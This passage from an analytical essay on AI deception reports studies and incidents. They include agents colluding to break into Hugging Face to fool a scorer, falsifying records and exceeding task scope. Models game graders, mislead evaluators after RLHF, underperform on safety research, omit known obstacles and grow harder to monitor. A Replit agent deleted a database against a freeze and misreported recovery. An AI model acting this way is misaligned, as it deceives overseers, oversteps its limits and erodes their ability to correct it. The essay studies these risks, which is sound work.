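Lies can also accumulate without any contact between instances if they all lean the same way, as the omissions in the example of ten safety investigations did. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured how consistently AI models fail. They gave a model the same task many times, usually at least 30, and divided its error into two parts:

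error = bias² + variance.

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one. Variance is how much its answers scatter around their average. The researchers define incoherence as variance's share of the total error. At 0, the model makes the same mistake every time, and at 1, its mistakes have no consistent direction.

For software repairs, they recorded whether each attempt passed each test. Suppose a model's code fails a particular test in 90 of 100 attempts. If a pass counts as 1 and a failure as 0, its average score is 0.1 and its error is 0.9. The squared bias is 0.9², or 0.81, and the variance is 0.1 × 0.9, or 0.09, so variance makes up 10% of the error. If the code fails in only 10 of 100 attempts, the error falls to 0.1 and the squared bias to 0.01. The variance is still 0.09, which is now 90% of the error.

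Hägele and his co-authors tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Qwen3 models of several sizes on science and general-knowledge questions, software repairs and questions about AI safety. The models' errors were more incoherent when they reasoned for longer or took more actions. The difficulty of the questions doesn't fully explain this, because longer attempts at the same question were also more incoherent than shorter ones, although they were about as accurate.

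Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors on easy questions and less consistent errors on the hardest ones, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy. Hägele and colleagues also trained small models to imitate a program that moves step by step toward the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As model size increased, the models improved faster at aiming for the right point than at following a steady path to it. The researchers conclude that advanced AI's failures at complex tasks will probably look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

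If that holds, it counts against strategic deception more than against the episode-bounded kind, because a schemer has to stay consistent for much longer. But the measure shows only whether an outcome repeats, and an occasional lie can still have a purpose. Suppose the login assistant lies about its tests in one run out of ten, always to hide a fault and get a better score. By the calculation above, 90% of that error counts as variance, but over a million runs the assistant would still produce 100,000 false reports.

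The choice of tasks limits the study more. Hägele and colleagues believe that their tasks involved no meaningful reward misspecification, a mismatch between what training rewards and what developers want. They worry that where such a mismatch exists, consistent errors would come to dominate as models improve, and they think their results make research on reward hacking relatively more important. Deception aimed at a grader arises from this mismatch, so the study leaves out the case most relevant to this question. The models it tested also date from 2025.

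The researchers found that when they averaged several of o4-mini's answers to the same question, the variance fell in proportion to the number of answers, but the bias stayed the same. This is less reassuring than it looks, because it means a group can be more consistent than its members. The researchers thought this kind of correction was impractical for real-world actions, which people usually can't undo and try again. Agents working in parallel can partly avoid that problem, since one can try something risky while the others wait to see what happens.

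### About 1,200 agents and one scorer

This is roughly what happened during the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. Mallen and his co-authors had interpreted the attack as score-seeking before anybody outside OpenAI knew how many agents had worked together. The fullest outside account is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, which evaluates advanced AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research. They spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' messages and reasoning.

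OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on a set of hacking tasks called ExploitGym. Each agent had to use one specified weakness in a program to retrieve a hidden piece of data. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30–40% of the programs can't be exploited that way, but OpenAI's agents received those tasks too. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but some, usually ones with impossible tasks, found a place to leave messages for others.

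About 1,200 agents used the main message board, based on a search of OpenAI's records that returned 1,196 transcripts. The investigators identified about 63,000 messages and 6,000 files and think several thousand more are among entries they couldn't classify, so they estimate a total of more than 70,000. An AI model that read all the transcripts counted about 700 agents in the attack, including those that only did preparatory work and some that may have taken part only briefly. Of the 533 agents that had already used the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% soon joined.

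Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct answer to any of the tasks. But they believed that the scorer would also read the record of their work and reject an answer obtained by a forbidden route, so they tried to make their cheating look legitimate. They hoped that Hugging Face's systems would hold clues about how the scorer worked. When an AI model classified the reasoning of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time, it labeled 97 as wanting information about the scorer or access to it, though the investigators didn't have time to check the labels carefully. But OpenAI's version of the scorer never read the records, so the agents could have passed by submitting the answers they already had.

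The projects outlasted many of the agents that worked on them. The agent that started the board gave its notes to another agent with the same task and more time left. This second agent sent out about a tenth of all assignments while it was active, and 9 of 30 randomly sampled agents had received work that could be traced back to it. Cooperation sometimes broke down, as when one agent gave the others about 40 seconds to object to a risky proposal, heard nothing and went ahead.

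Most of the deception targeted the scorer. At least 96 transcripts, about 7%, contained entries that agents had falsified, though the ones Wijk and colleagues found looked like small tests. They found only weak and rare signs of agents reasoning about how to avoid human notice. The clearest examples were agents that gave harmless-sounding descriptions to malicious material they sent to Hugging Face.

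Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task. One decided that another agent's activity was malicious and refused to take part. The investigators give this as an example and don't say how many others refused. Another agent chose not to restart or delete Hugging Face's machines but kept using stolen access. A third objected to emailing a real researcher under false pretences, although it had supplied much of what the attack depended on. These objections rarely had much effect. One agent acknowledged that the attack was out of scope but reasoned: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

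### Why agents gave up their own runs

The incident shows that AIs with short-term aims can deceive collectively when those aims coincide. Nearly all the agents wanted to get past what they took to be the same scorer, and each could use what the others discovered. As far as the investigators could tell, the agents' reasons didn't extend beyond the evaluation. Coinciding aims give separate instances a reason to work together, which Cotra's takeover scenario had left unexplained.

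But the agents cooperated more than selfish score-seekers should. In theory, such agents would read other agents' findings and withhold their own, or bargain over them. Wijk and colleagues noticed no free-riding of this kind, although agents did prefer work that would help with their own tasks. Explicit trades were rare, and agents usually gave away what they had learned with no clear benefit to themselves.

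Some agents went further and ran experiments that could ruin their own chances. The organisers looked for agents that had little time left, or that had already seen the answer to their task and so expected the scorer to fail them. One such agent still had a very large budget and hesitated to end its run early. Others urged it to go ahead, and it concluded: "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." Another agreed to an experiment, tried to postpone it by two hours, and appears to have given in when told that the result would save hundreds of others.

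Not every agent accepted the risk. The one that first proposed a way to send information about the scorer back to the group cancelled its own attempt minutes before submitting its work. As we would expect of a score-seeker, it weighed the risk to its task, which it put at perhaps more than 20%, against the chance that the experiment would help, which it put at less than 5%.

A small amount of concern for other agents would account for much of this pattern. Suppose an agent gives another agent's score a weight w, where its own score has a weight of 1. It will accept an experiment if

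w × (total gain to the others) > its own expected loss.

If the result would raise the chances of 300 agents by 2 percentage points each, the total gain is 6. An agent that thinks it has only a 3% chance of passing will volunteer if w is above 0.005, but one with a 60% chance will volunteer only if w is above 0.1. This would explain why recruiters went to agents that had little to lose. A purely selfish agent has w = 0 and would never accept a real loss, though it might agree to a request if it believed it had no chance of passing.

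It is unclear where such concern might come from. An OpenAI researcher told the investigators that the company had trained the agents to collaborate in certain situations. Some agents may also have treated messages on the board as instructions; one reasoned that it should "obey collective". About 95% of the agents in the attack were copies of a single experimental model, so they may have regarded the group as an extension of themselves, as Woodruff's account would suggest.

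If agents were following instructions from the board, developers could do a lot to prevent cooperation by keeping instances apart and teaching them whose instructions to follow. If the model values all its copies, cooperation is likely to reappear wherever copies can communicate, and might continue even if they were offered a reward for informing on each other. Valuing its copies would be closer to scheming, because the model's aim would extend beyond its own episode.

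Nobody offered such a reward in July, so Mallen's expectation that instances would inform on one another remains untested. The July case matches the version of the two-agent example in which the supervisor offers nothing. Across about 1,300 transcripts, the investigators found only three to six agents that considered alerting people, and none did. Some thought it wasn't their task, and others saw no easy way to do it.

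The conditions also differed from those under which Drexler expected collusion to be difficult, where varied systems have opposing objectives and no memory of each other. Here most of the agents were the same model, the message board served as their memory, and the scoring gave none of them a reason to expose the rest. One agent's refusal therefore did nothing to stop the others. A shared board could also spread new motives between instances, which is the kind of drift Mallen worries about.

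### How far one evaluation can be trusted

Wijk and colleagues could not run the model responsible for most of the attack because OpenAI had restricted access to it. Their agreement with the company covered seven questions and the period from 26 June to 13 July. It excluded how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern and whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances. Almost all their evidence came from 7 July onward. Their transcripts came mainly from agents that had used the board, so they contain little information about the tens of thousands of others.

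The investigators had so much material that they had to rely heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model, to read the transcripts. About 5% of the agents in the attack were also Sol. It made mistakes and often adopted the point of view of the agents it was reading about. The investigators noticed no deliberate lies but couldn't rule them out. They also warn that Sol may have exaggerated how impressive and well coordinated the agents were.

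OpenAI could remove non-public information from the published account. The investigators say that, except where they note otherwise, it removed nothing important to their conclusions. They accepted no payment apart from free use of OpenAI's models for the analysis, worth about $400,000. Critics object to calling the investigation independent when OpenAI had so much influence over its terms. The objection is fair, but it gives less reason to suspect that the account overstates the cooperation than that it leaves out something worse.

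Sceptics attribute the incident to one unusually permissive evaluation. The agents in ExploitGym were told to hack, and OpenAI had turned off the filters that would normally block hacking by GPT-5.6 Sol. Many of the tasks were impossible, so agents with large budgets had little to do except look for ways to cheat. Instructions that ruled out other methods also encouraged them to imagine a strict scorer. On this view, the same models might behave well on ordinary work.

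This is a better explanation of why the agents cheated than of why they helped one another. OpenAI researchers told the investigators that the models had tended to set up unauthorised message boards since at least May, and incidents at other companies have involved similar boards. Platformer's *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought* reports that a separate study by the UK's AI Security Institute found that every model it tested tried to cheat at least sometimes. But cheating alone is not evidence of cooperation, and the evidence that agents will sacrifice their own runs comes mainly from this one case.

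In a personal post, Cotra went well beyond the joint findings, writing that the incident felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover", with AIs first taking over the company that built them. She thinks that within six months, advanced agents will probably be able to sustain a hidden operation inside an AI company. Such an operation could then recruit more capable models as the company developed them. Her percentage is an impression, and it depends on future agents having longer-term aims and making more effort to deceive people than the agents in this incident did.

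Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote that the attack demonstrated "a culture of emergent cooperation among AI systems", and worries that AIs may coordinate better and much faster than people. According to Platformer, OpenAI has also disclosed that agents gained full administrator access to one of its research clusters between 13 and 19 July, mostly after the period the investigators examined. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel pointed out that the public evidence doesn't rule out that the agents set up a lasting presence there, though he doubts that they did.

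A more direct test would give similar agents the same impossible tasks and a shared board, and offer some of them a believable reward for reporting the others. If they reported them, the cooperation in July would look like a result of badly chosen incentives. If they kept quiet and scored lower because of it, it would be hard to keep treating their aims as confined to one episode.

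## Whether deception within a task is easier to catch, and stays so as AI improves

The agents that broke into Hugging Face made little effort to hide from people, which is roughly what the reassuring view predicts of an AI that cares only about its current task. But they worked hard to mislead the scorer, which they thought could still fail them. An AI whose aims stop at the end of an episode has reason to hide from anyone who might lower its score before then, and in ordinary use that is often the person reading its work. How easily people catch this deception therefore depends on how often it happens and how well they can judge the work.

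### Why frequent deception should be noticed

Suppose people give an AI system 1,000,000 tasks a day and it deceives them on 1% of those tasks, or 10,000. Auditors check a random 5% of all tasks, so they examine about 500 of the deceptive ones. If they recognise half of those, they find 250 a day and 9,750 pass. These figures are invented, but the calculation works for any others:

found per day = tasks × share that are deceptive × share audited × share recognised.

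The auditors miss 97.5% of the deceptions, so they do little to protect someone who receives a false report. But they learn within a day that the system deceives people, and 250 examples should give them a good idea of when it does. Developers can then change the training or stop using the system for some kinds of work.

A schemer could deceive people much less often. If it deceives them only once, the same audits have a 2.5% chance of catching it. If it deceives them once a day, the audits have about a 53% chance of catching at least one case within 30 days. Even these estimates are optimistic, because a schemer could pick a task that it expects nobody to check. A score-seeker might also prefer to cheat only on unchecked tasks, but it needs a good score on its current task, so it can't wait for a better moment.

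Now suppose the auditors recognise only 1% of the deceptions they examine, so that on average they find five a day and miss 9,995. Because deception is so frequent, they are still more than 99% likely to find at least one case each day. But five cases are easier to dismiss than 250, especially if the auditors also make mistakes. If they wrongly flag 0.5% of the honest tasks they check, they raise about 248 false alarms a day. About half of their alarms are then real if they recognise half of the deceptions, but only about 2% are if they recognise 1%.

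The count can also be a misleading measure of progress. The auditors would find five deceptions a day if the system still deceived in 1% of tasks but had become harder to catch. They would also find five if their skill had stayed the same and the system had cut its deception to 0.02% of tasks. They would miss 9,995 deceptions a day in the first case and 195 in the second, but they can't tell from the count which has happened.

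Some real models have cheated when detection seemed almost certain. *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* describes tests on snapshots from the training of OpenAI's o3. The prompt gave the model an instruction and hinted that it would score better by ignoring the instruction and answering with an odd number. Late in capabilities training, before safety training, the model still sometimes followed the hint when the prompt said that nearly all responses would be checked against the instructions, or that a person would read its reasoning after any violation. In those cases it often decided that the threat was a bluff.

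An auditor could easily catch a model like this, but catching it doesn't show what its goals are. Some people found the results less worrying because they saw the model as "just a reward-on-the-episode seeker". One of the researchers replied that "we can't tell what it is". When a commenter said a schemer would be unlikely to risk such an obvious trick, the researcher answered that small misbehaviour rarely leads to the kind of retraining that would remove a hidden goal, so a schemer might reasonably think it was giving nothing away. The researcher still doubted that this particular model was pursuing a long-term goal, mainly because it wasn't capable enough.

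### When the judge decides the reward

In the audit example, the auditors' skill is fixed. Critics of the reassuring view expect it to fall, because training rewards a system for whatever its judge approves of, including errors the judge can't see.

Suppose half of a system's wrong answers contain obvious errors and half contain subtle ones. A judge rejects 90% of the answers with obvious errors and 10% of those with subtle errors, so it rejects half of the wrong answers overall. Suppose also that each round of training reweights the two kinds in proportion to how often they get past the judge. After one round, 90% of the wrong answers contain subtle errors, and the judge rejects only 18% of all wrong answers. After two rounds, it rejects 11%. The judge is as careful as before, no single error has become harder to spot, and the system need not have planned anything. Real training is messier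 than this, and it should also make right answers more common.

Deception within a task could become harder to catch as AI improves, because a more capable system can find more ways to make a wrong answer look right, and people tend to give it harder work, which they are less able to check. But it will also find the right answer more often, and then it has less reason to mislead anyone. Deception might well become rarer on tasks of a fixed difficulty, but this may not help much because companies usually move on to harder ones.

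Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) demonstrated the basic effect of training on approval in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers collect people's judgements of a model's answers, train a second model to predict those judgements, and then train the first model to score well on the predictions. In many earlier experiments, researchers had told models to deceive people or deliberately rewarded them for it. Wen and colleagues tested whether ordinary training could produce misleading answers without such instructions or rewards.

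The researchers used two small language models and two kinds of task. In one, a model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. The researchers trained this model twice, once with rewards based on people's judgements of similar arguments and once with rewards based on Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare replies from different models. In the other task, a model wrote a program, which was correct only if it passed every test in a set of 34 on average. Human evaluators in a pilot study had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the researchers imitated them by rewarding a program if it passed the two simplest tests in the set.

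People then judged the models' answers, from before and after this training, to 250 questions of each kind. For the passages, 35 experienced readers had three minutes per answer. For the programs, ten students who knew Python had ten minutes per answer and could write and run their own tests. They earned more for correct judgements and didn't know whether an answer came from before or after the training.

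| Task and source of reward | Wrong answers accepted, before → after | All judgements that were mistaken, before → after |
|---|---:|---:|
| Passages, judgements of similar arguments | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Passages, Chatbot Arena preferences | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

Wen and colleagues measured how often people accepted wrong answers only on questions that both versions of a model got wrong, so the rise in acceptance doesn't come from a change in which questions the models failed. Training raised the share of answers that people approved by 6.0 to 14.3 percentage points, but the answers were hardly more correct, so a developer who looked only at approval would have thought the models were improving.

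The evaluators put at least as much effort into checking the later model. They used the full three minutes on the passages, and on the programs they spent slightly longer (558 seconds, compared with 540) and wrote slightly more tests. But the later model argued for wrong answers more consistently and with more convincing evidence, some of it invented, and its wrong programs could pass every test an evaluator wrote.

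With Chatbot Arena preferences, people rejected 53.3% of the wrong answers before training and 29.8% after. In the audit example, auditors would find about 267 of the 500 deceptive tasks they examined at the first rate and 149 at the second.

But the experiment compares the same model before and after one kind of training, not weaker models with stronger ones, so it can't show that detection gets worse as ability increases. The models were also small, and the evaluators had only minutes and no help from AI. It is unclear whether the models had any internal sign that their answers were wrong. Under Park and colleagues' definition, the answers count as deception either way, because the evaluators' false beliefs helped the models win approval. But whether such a sign exists may matter a great deal for detecting the deception from inside the model.

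### Cheating in newer models

More recent studies have measured how often models cheat. Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, tested models for specification gaming, which some researchers call reward hacking. They built eight settings, each with a loophole, and several loopholes involved misleading someone. An email assistant could hide a message that recommended replacing it. A sales agent could reach its quota by recording invalid sales. In a data-entry task, one file that should have contained instructions was empty, and the program that graded the work checked only the format of each answer. In one run, Claude Sonnet 3.7 read that program, saw this and made up a summary of the missing article.

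Every leading model tested exploited the loopholes at least sometimes in most of the settings. The researchers also compared four open models before and after reinforcement learning meant to improve their reasoning. All four cheated more after the training, by between 32% and 170%. Coding tasks accounted for most of the increase, possibly because this training uses many coding problems. Before the training, some of the models also had trouble getting far enough in the harder settings to cheat at all. When allowed more reasoning, all the leading models cheated somewhat more often, but the effect was weak and varied by setting.

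If a system's deception rose from 1% of tasks to 2.7%, an increase of 170%, auditors who examine 50,000 tasks a day and recognise half of the deception in them would find 675 cases a day instead of 250. More frequent cheating is easier to notice if the auditors' skill stays the same. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues couldn't test whether it does, because they had put the loopholes there themselves and knew where to look. They also chose loopholes that take little skill to exploit, and they acknowledge that they may have missed more complicated cheating. The leading models they tested date from 2025.

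When the grader rewards what the developers want, an ordinary audit can't distinguish a model that cares about the developers' wishes from one that cares only about the grader, because both behave identically. Højmark and colleagues can separate the two by changing what a model believes about the grader, the method they used to test whether o3 would break a promise. They also applied it to harmless coding style choices, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks. Across four snapshots from o3's training, the model increasingly sided with the grader against users and OpenAI's leadership. Its preferences among the other parties changed comparatively little.

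They tried the method on models that Redwood Research had trained to cheat on coding tests. On one style question, the cheating version of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, shifted its choices toward the grader's preference by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original. For Kimi K2.5, another open model, the shift was 15 points, compared with 2 for the original. This roughly matches what Redwood had already noticed, which was that Kimi seemed to have learned to cheat less strongly.

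A model that aims for high scores will tend to score well on honesty tests too, so a high score no longer distinguishes an honest model from one that is honest only when honesty appears to be graded. Højmark and colleagues suggest using their measure during training as an early warning that a model has begun to prioritize satisfying the grader. They are unsure how long it will keep working, because a more capable model might notice that someone had altered its beliefs and hide its preferences.

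Undetected cheating can also distort measurements of what a model can do. In June 2026, METR reported its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, in which it tried to estimate the model's time horizon, meaning the length of task, measured by how long it takes skilled people, that a model can complete half the time. METR detected cheating by the model more often than with any other public model it had tested using the same agent software. It counted as cheating any attempt to exploit faults in the test or use a forbidden method. The result depended on what it did with those runs:

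| Treatment of detected cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---:|---:|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave it out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range the tests can measure reliably |

METR usually counts cheating as failure, but it didn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. Excluding the cheating runs removed all the data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. Even the lowest estimate depends on METR having caught the cheating, because any cheating run it missed would have counted as a success and raised the estimate.

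METR nevertheless found the model's behaviour partly reassuring. The model had cheated and concealed misbehaviour fairly openly, and OpenAI had found and shared incidents from its own use of the model. METR took this as a sign that OpenAI would also notice something worse, such as systematic power-seeking. It gave some credit to OpenAI's decision not to train the model against its written reasoning, since such training would have pushed the model to hide its intentions. But METR's inference is stronger for score-seekers than for schemers. A schemer would probably take much more care over a plan to gain power than over cheating on a software test, so catching the cheating is weak evidence that anyone would catch the plan.

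METR also warned that it might become more worried if later models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to avoid detection. Auditors who find five cases where they used to find 250 face the same doubt. METR thought a test before release couldn't resolve it, and that someone would need deep access to the company's internal systems. METR also evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement that required OpenAI to approve the published account, although it says OpenAI's review changed none of its conclusions.

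### When a model's reasoning is harder to read

Auditors can often examine a model's reasoning as well as its finished work. Many models write out their reasoning as they go (the chain of thought), and developers use other AI models to search it for signs of trouble. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) defines monitorability as how reliably monitors can detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. A model that writes down its intention to cheat is easier to monitor than one that cheats without mentioning it.

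OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledged that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, was less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol. The model's documentation called the decrease "substantial", as The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* reported. Most of the evidence came from tests in which OpenAI had instructed Astra to avoid its monitors. These tests show what the model can do when it tries, not how often it tries in normal use.

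OpenAI also reported that Astra was better aligned than its predecessor, Sol. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 of the company's own coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour. This could mean that Astra misbehaved about half as often, or that it misbehaved just as often and the monitors were half as good at catching it. OpenAI's other tests also showed Astra staying within its limits more reliably, so some real improvement is likely. But a model that recognises a test can behave well during it, so these results can't show how much of the fall in flags came from better behaviour.

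The pattern continued in the next release. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's post *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, which quotes OpenAI's documentation for the two models, notes that both performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were more likely to leave known obstacles out of reports on their work. GPT-6.2 Astra was also harder to monitor in some tests. Leaving out a known obstacle is similar to announcing that all tests pass, but it is harder to spot because the report contains no false sentence to check. Mowshowitz expects tests to become more misleading as models improve, so he reads similar scores as a sign that developers are losing ground. If he is wrong about the tests, similar scores could mean that little has changed.

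Pachocki and colleagues (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, expect models to continue to become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as developers scale them up. At OpenAI, they studied how well models can reason without writing their reasoning down and how well they can control what they write. Several ordinary steps in building better models improved one or the other, though the researchers call both abilities imperfect proxies for monitorability. Their forecast covers only written reasoning, and auditors could still examine a model's actions, results or internal activity.

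Monitors can miss problems other than deception. According to *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, also by Mowshowitz, OpenAI's monitors failed to flag most sessions in which the model did unnecessarily poor work on safety research, but the company had no evidence the underperformance was strategic.

### Judges with AI assistance

Detection may still improve, because auditors can use AI too. AI monitors can check every task, which would be impractical for human auditors. If they check all 1,000,000 tasks in the example and recognise half of the deceptions, they find 5,000 a day, or 100 if they recognise only 1%. Checking everything therefore makes up for some loss of skill, but it also multiplies the false alarms. At the same error rate of 0.5%, the monitors would wrongly flag 4,950 honest tasks a day. If they recognised only 1% of the deceptions, the developer would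 have to look through about 50 false alarms for each real one.

OpenAI now monitors all external use of Astra in which the model can operate tools, which OpenAI says takes significant computing power. Automatic probes look for patterns in the model's internal activity, other models review its reasoning and actions, and AI investigators can study a whole record and decide whether to alert a person. To test this system, OpenAI replayed the records of the Hugging Face incident. According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their test environment, more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face.

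Replaying a known incident is an easy test, because the developers already know what the system should find. A second case, from September 2026, is better evidence. A model in training got onto the internet when it shouldn't have, and Business Today reports that the system flagged the breach within 15 minutes, while the training was still running, and that a person began to review the alert three minutes later. But both cases involved agents breaking out of a restricted environment, which leaves clear traces in computer records. To catch a false impression in a research summary, which leaves no such trace, the monitor must be able to judge the research.

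For judgements of that sort, researchers have tried using AI to criticise answers, write extra tests, break a task into smaller parts or argue both sides of a question before a human judge. Wen and colleagues observed in 2024 that most of this work had not measured whether the help catches errors that look convincing. That depends on whether the helper has knowledge that the deceptive model couldn't take into account. A copy of the same model may well lack such knowledge, since the two are likely to share blind spots.

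### Better scoring and honesty training

Developers can also reduce a model's incentive to mislead its judge. When Wen and colleagues rewarded their models for true correctness instead of apparent correctness, the models gave more right answers, and their wrong answers misled people far less often. This is good evidence that the misleading answers came from flaws in the reward rather than from reinforcement learning itself. But the researchers could do this only because they already had the right answers, which nobody has for many of the tasks people most want help with.

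Giving a model an honest way to fail can help too. When Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues let models skip anything they couldn't solve on a data-entry task, xAI's Grok 4 made up an answer in 7% of runs, and every other model did so in fewer than 3%. Telling models what to do if they couldn't finish worked less well on the coding tasks. Telling them not to use the particular loophole reduced cheating in almost all models, and brought it close to zero on the sales task. But the researchers point out that developers can't give this instruction if they don't know where the loopholes are.

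The effect of training for honesty is less certain. The finished version of o3 followed the odd-number hint less often than the late snapshot did, and safety training presumably explains much of the difference. A commenter on *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* thought the training had changed the model mostly for the right reasons. One of the researchers disagreed, arguing that the model had improved partly by learning to recognise tests, and pointed out that o3 still cheated in real use.

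The late snapshot's behaviour in the promise-breaking experiment is consistent with both views. It usually kept its promise when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty, but usually broke it when it believed that the grader rewarded finishing the task. Rewarding honesty can therefore produce honest behaviour, but if honesty training mainly teaches a model where people are checking for honesty, it will have the least effect where nobody checks. Højmark and colleagues mention preliminary support for this worry from earlier work, in which training models not to scheme carried over to new situations significantly less well when the model was more aware of its graders.

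Some models cheat much less than others, which shows that greater ability doesn't determine how much a model deceives. In the eight settings that Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues built, Grok 4 cheated most and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4 cheated least. These rankings don't necessarily last. In the experiments by Xu and colleagues, a later Anthropic model, Claude Opus 5, deceived much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol on coding tasks, both with and without an added reason to deceive. Sol's detected cheating, however, set a record at METR. The tests measure different things, so a model that does well on one may do badly on another.

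### Comparing the two kinds of deception

None of these studies tracks how often people catch each kind of deception as models become more capable. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues measured how often models cheated, and METR evaluated a single model. OpenAI's comparison of successive models comes closer, but it mostly tested models instructed to avoid monitoring, and it doesn't distinguish a model protecting its score on the current task from one protecting a long-term plan.

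Wen and colleagues compared how well a probe, a small program that reads a model's internal activity, detects both kinds of deception, although only at a single level of AI ability. Other researchers had used a probe to detect flawed code from a "sleeper agent", a model they had deliberately trained to write flawed programs whenever a certain trigger appeared in its instructions. That probe scored 99.3% on a scale where 50% is guessing and 100% is perfect. Wen and colleagues tried a similar probe with some improvements. It could still detect the sleeper agent's bad behaviour, but it did little better than guessing on wrong programs from their own programming model, which had learned to please its judge.

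In this case the planted, conditional deception was easier to detect than the kind that came from seeking approval, contrary to the reassuring view. But the sleeper agent is a poor substitute for a schemer. Its developers trained it to respond to a trigger, and it had no goal that the flawed code would advance. The approval-trained model may also have had nothing inside it corresponding to "this is wrong", in which case the probe had nothing to find. A schemer would have to know what it was hiding, which might give a probe something to detect, but nobody has a confirmed natural schemer to test this on.

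If AI reasoning becomes harder to monitor, the search for schemers will probably suffer more than the search for score-seekers. An auditor can expose the login assistant's false report by rerunning its tests, without knowing anything about its reasoning. But if a schemer has planted a fault that no test covers, the plan might appear only in its reasoning. Deception within a task could therefore remain easier to catch than long-term deception, even if both become harder to catch than they are today. The advantage is smallest on work that nobody can check by its results, because an auditor would need to understand the AI's reasoning to catch either kind of deception.

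## Harm from one misleading output that cannot be undone

Audits can soon reveal that an AI system deceives people, but this helps someone who has already relied on a false report only if the harm can still be undone. A manager who learns after a week that a summary skipped half the files can still read them, but if a hospital was falsely told that its dosing software had been tested, a patient may have died by the time it learns the truth a week later.

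### What catching a deception afterwards can save

A simple formula separates the two situations. For each deceptive output,

expected loss = (1 − b) × [r × L + (1 − r) × h × T].

Here b is the chance that somebody catches the deception before anyone acts on it, r is the share of cases in which the harm is irreversible, and L is the loss in those cases. In the other cases, the harm grows by h a day for T days, until somebody discovers the deception and stops it.

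Suppose b is 0.9, r is 0.01, L is $1,000,000, h is $1,000 and T is 10. All these figures are invented. The irreversible cases contribute 0.01 × $1,000,000, or $10,000, to the bracket, and the others contribute 0.99 × $1,000 × 10, or $9,900. The expected loss is a tenth of the total, which is $1,990. Changing one figure at a time gives:

| Change | Expected loss |
|---|---:|
| None | $1,990 |
| Discovery after 5 days instead of 10 | $1,495 |
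| Discovery immediately after someone acts | $1,000 |
| 95% caught before anyone acts, instead of 90% | $995 |
| One irreversible case in 1,000, instead of one in 100 | $1,099 |

Perfect audits, which find every deception the moment after someone acts on it, save slightly less than a modest improvement in checking beforehand. The advantage of checking beforehand grows as the stakes rise. If the irreversible loss L is $100 million, the expected loss is $100,990, and halving the time to discovery saves only $495.

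The formula treats r as fixed, but delay can make harm irreversible. If a company overwrites its backups every 30 days, it can recover from a deletion discovered on day 29 but not from one discovered on day 31.

The formula doesn't include motive, but motive can affect its values. A schemer can wait until b is low and L is enormous, while a score-seeker will usually lie when less is at stake. But how often a score-seeker's lies cause irreversible harm depends on the work people give it, and that work is no safer because the score-seeker cares only about the current episode.

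In *Low-stakes alignment*, Christiano describes the conditions under which people can rely on correcting a system afterwards. He calls a situation low-stakes if people care very little about any small number of decisions, and only about the average over a period much longer than developers need to collect new data and retrain the system. Let ρ be the most that a single decision can change the outcome, and k the delay, counted in decisions, before retraining takes effect. Christiano argues that over n decisions, retraining can keep the total loss, compared with a system that has the right goals, within a constant multiple of

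ρ × k × √n.

If n grows from 10,000 to 1,000,000, √n grows only from 100 to 1,000, so the average loss per decision falls by 90%. The system behaves badly whenever its work changes, until retraining corrects it.

This guarantee is useful only if ρ × k, the damage that AI can do before retraining, is small compared with everything at stake. It also assumes that training measures every loss correctly, which Christiano says nobody can really do, because some consequences take years to appear. Deception makes this assumption less realistic, since an undiscovered false report looks like a success and retraining reinforces it. The gradual loss of control that Christiano worries about could also still happen in a low-stakes world, in "a thousand tiny pieces". One reader of his post commented that existing techniques are probably enough for the low-stakes problem. If so, most of the remaining risk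 is sudden, irreversible harm.

### Two deleted databases

In July 2025, the software entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was testing a coding agent made by Replit when it deleted a live database. Fortune (2025) reported that the database held records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies, and that Lemkin had ordered a freeze on all changes. The agent then told him that Replit's rollback function couldn't restore the data, but he recovered it.

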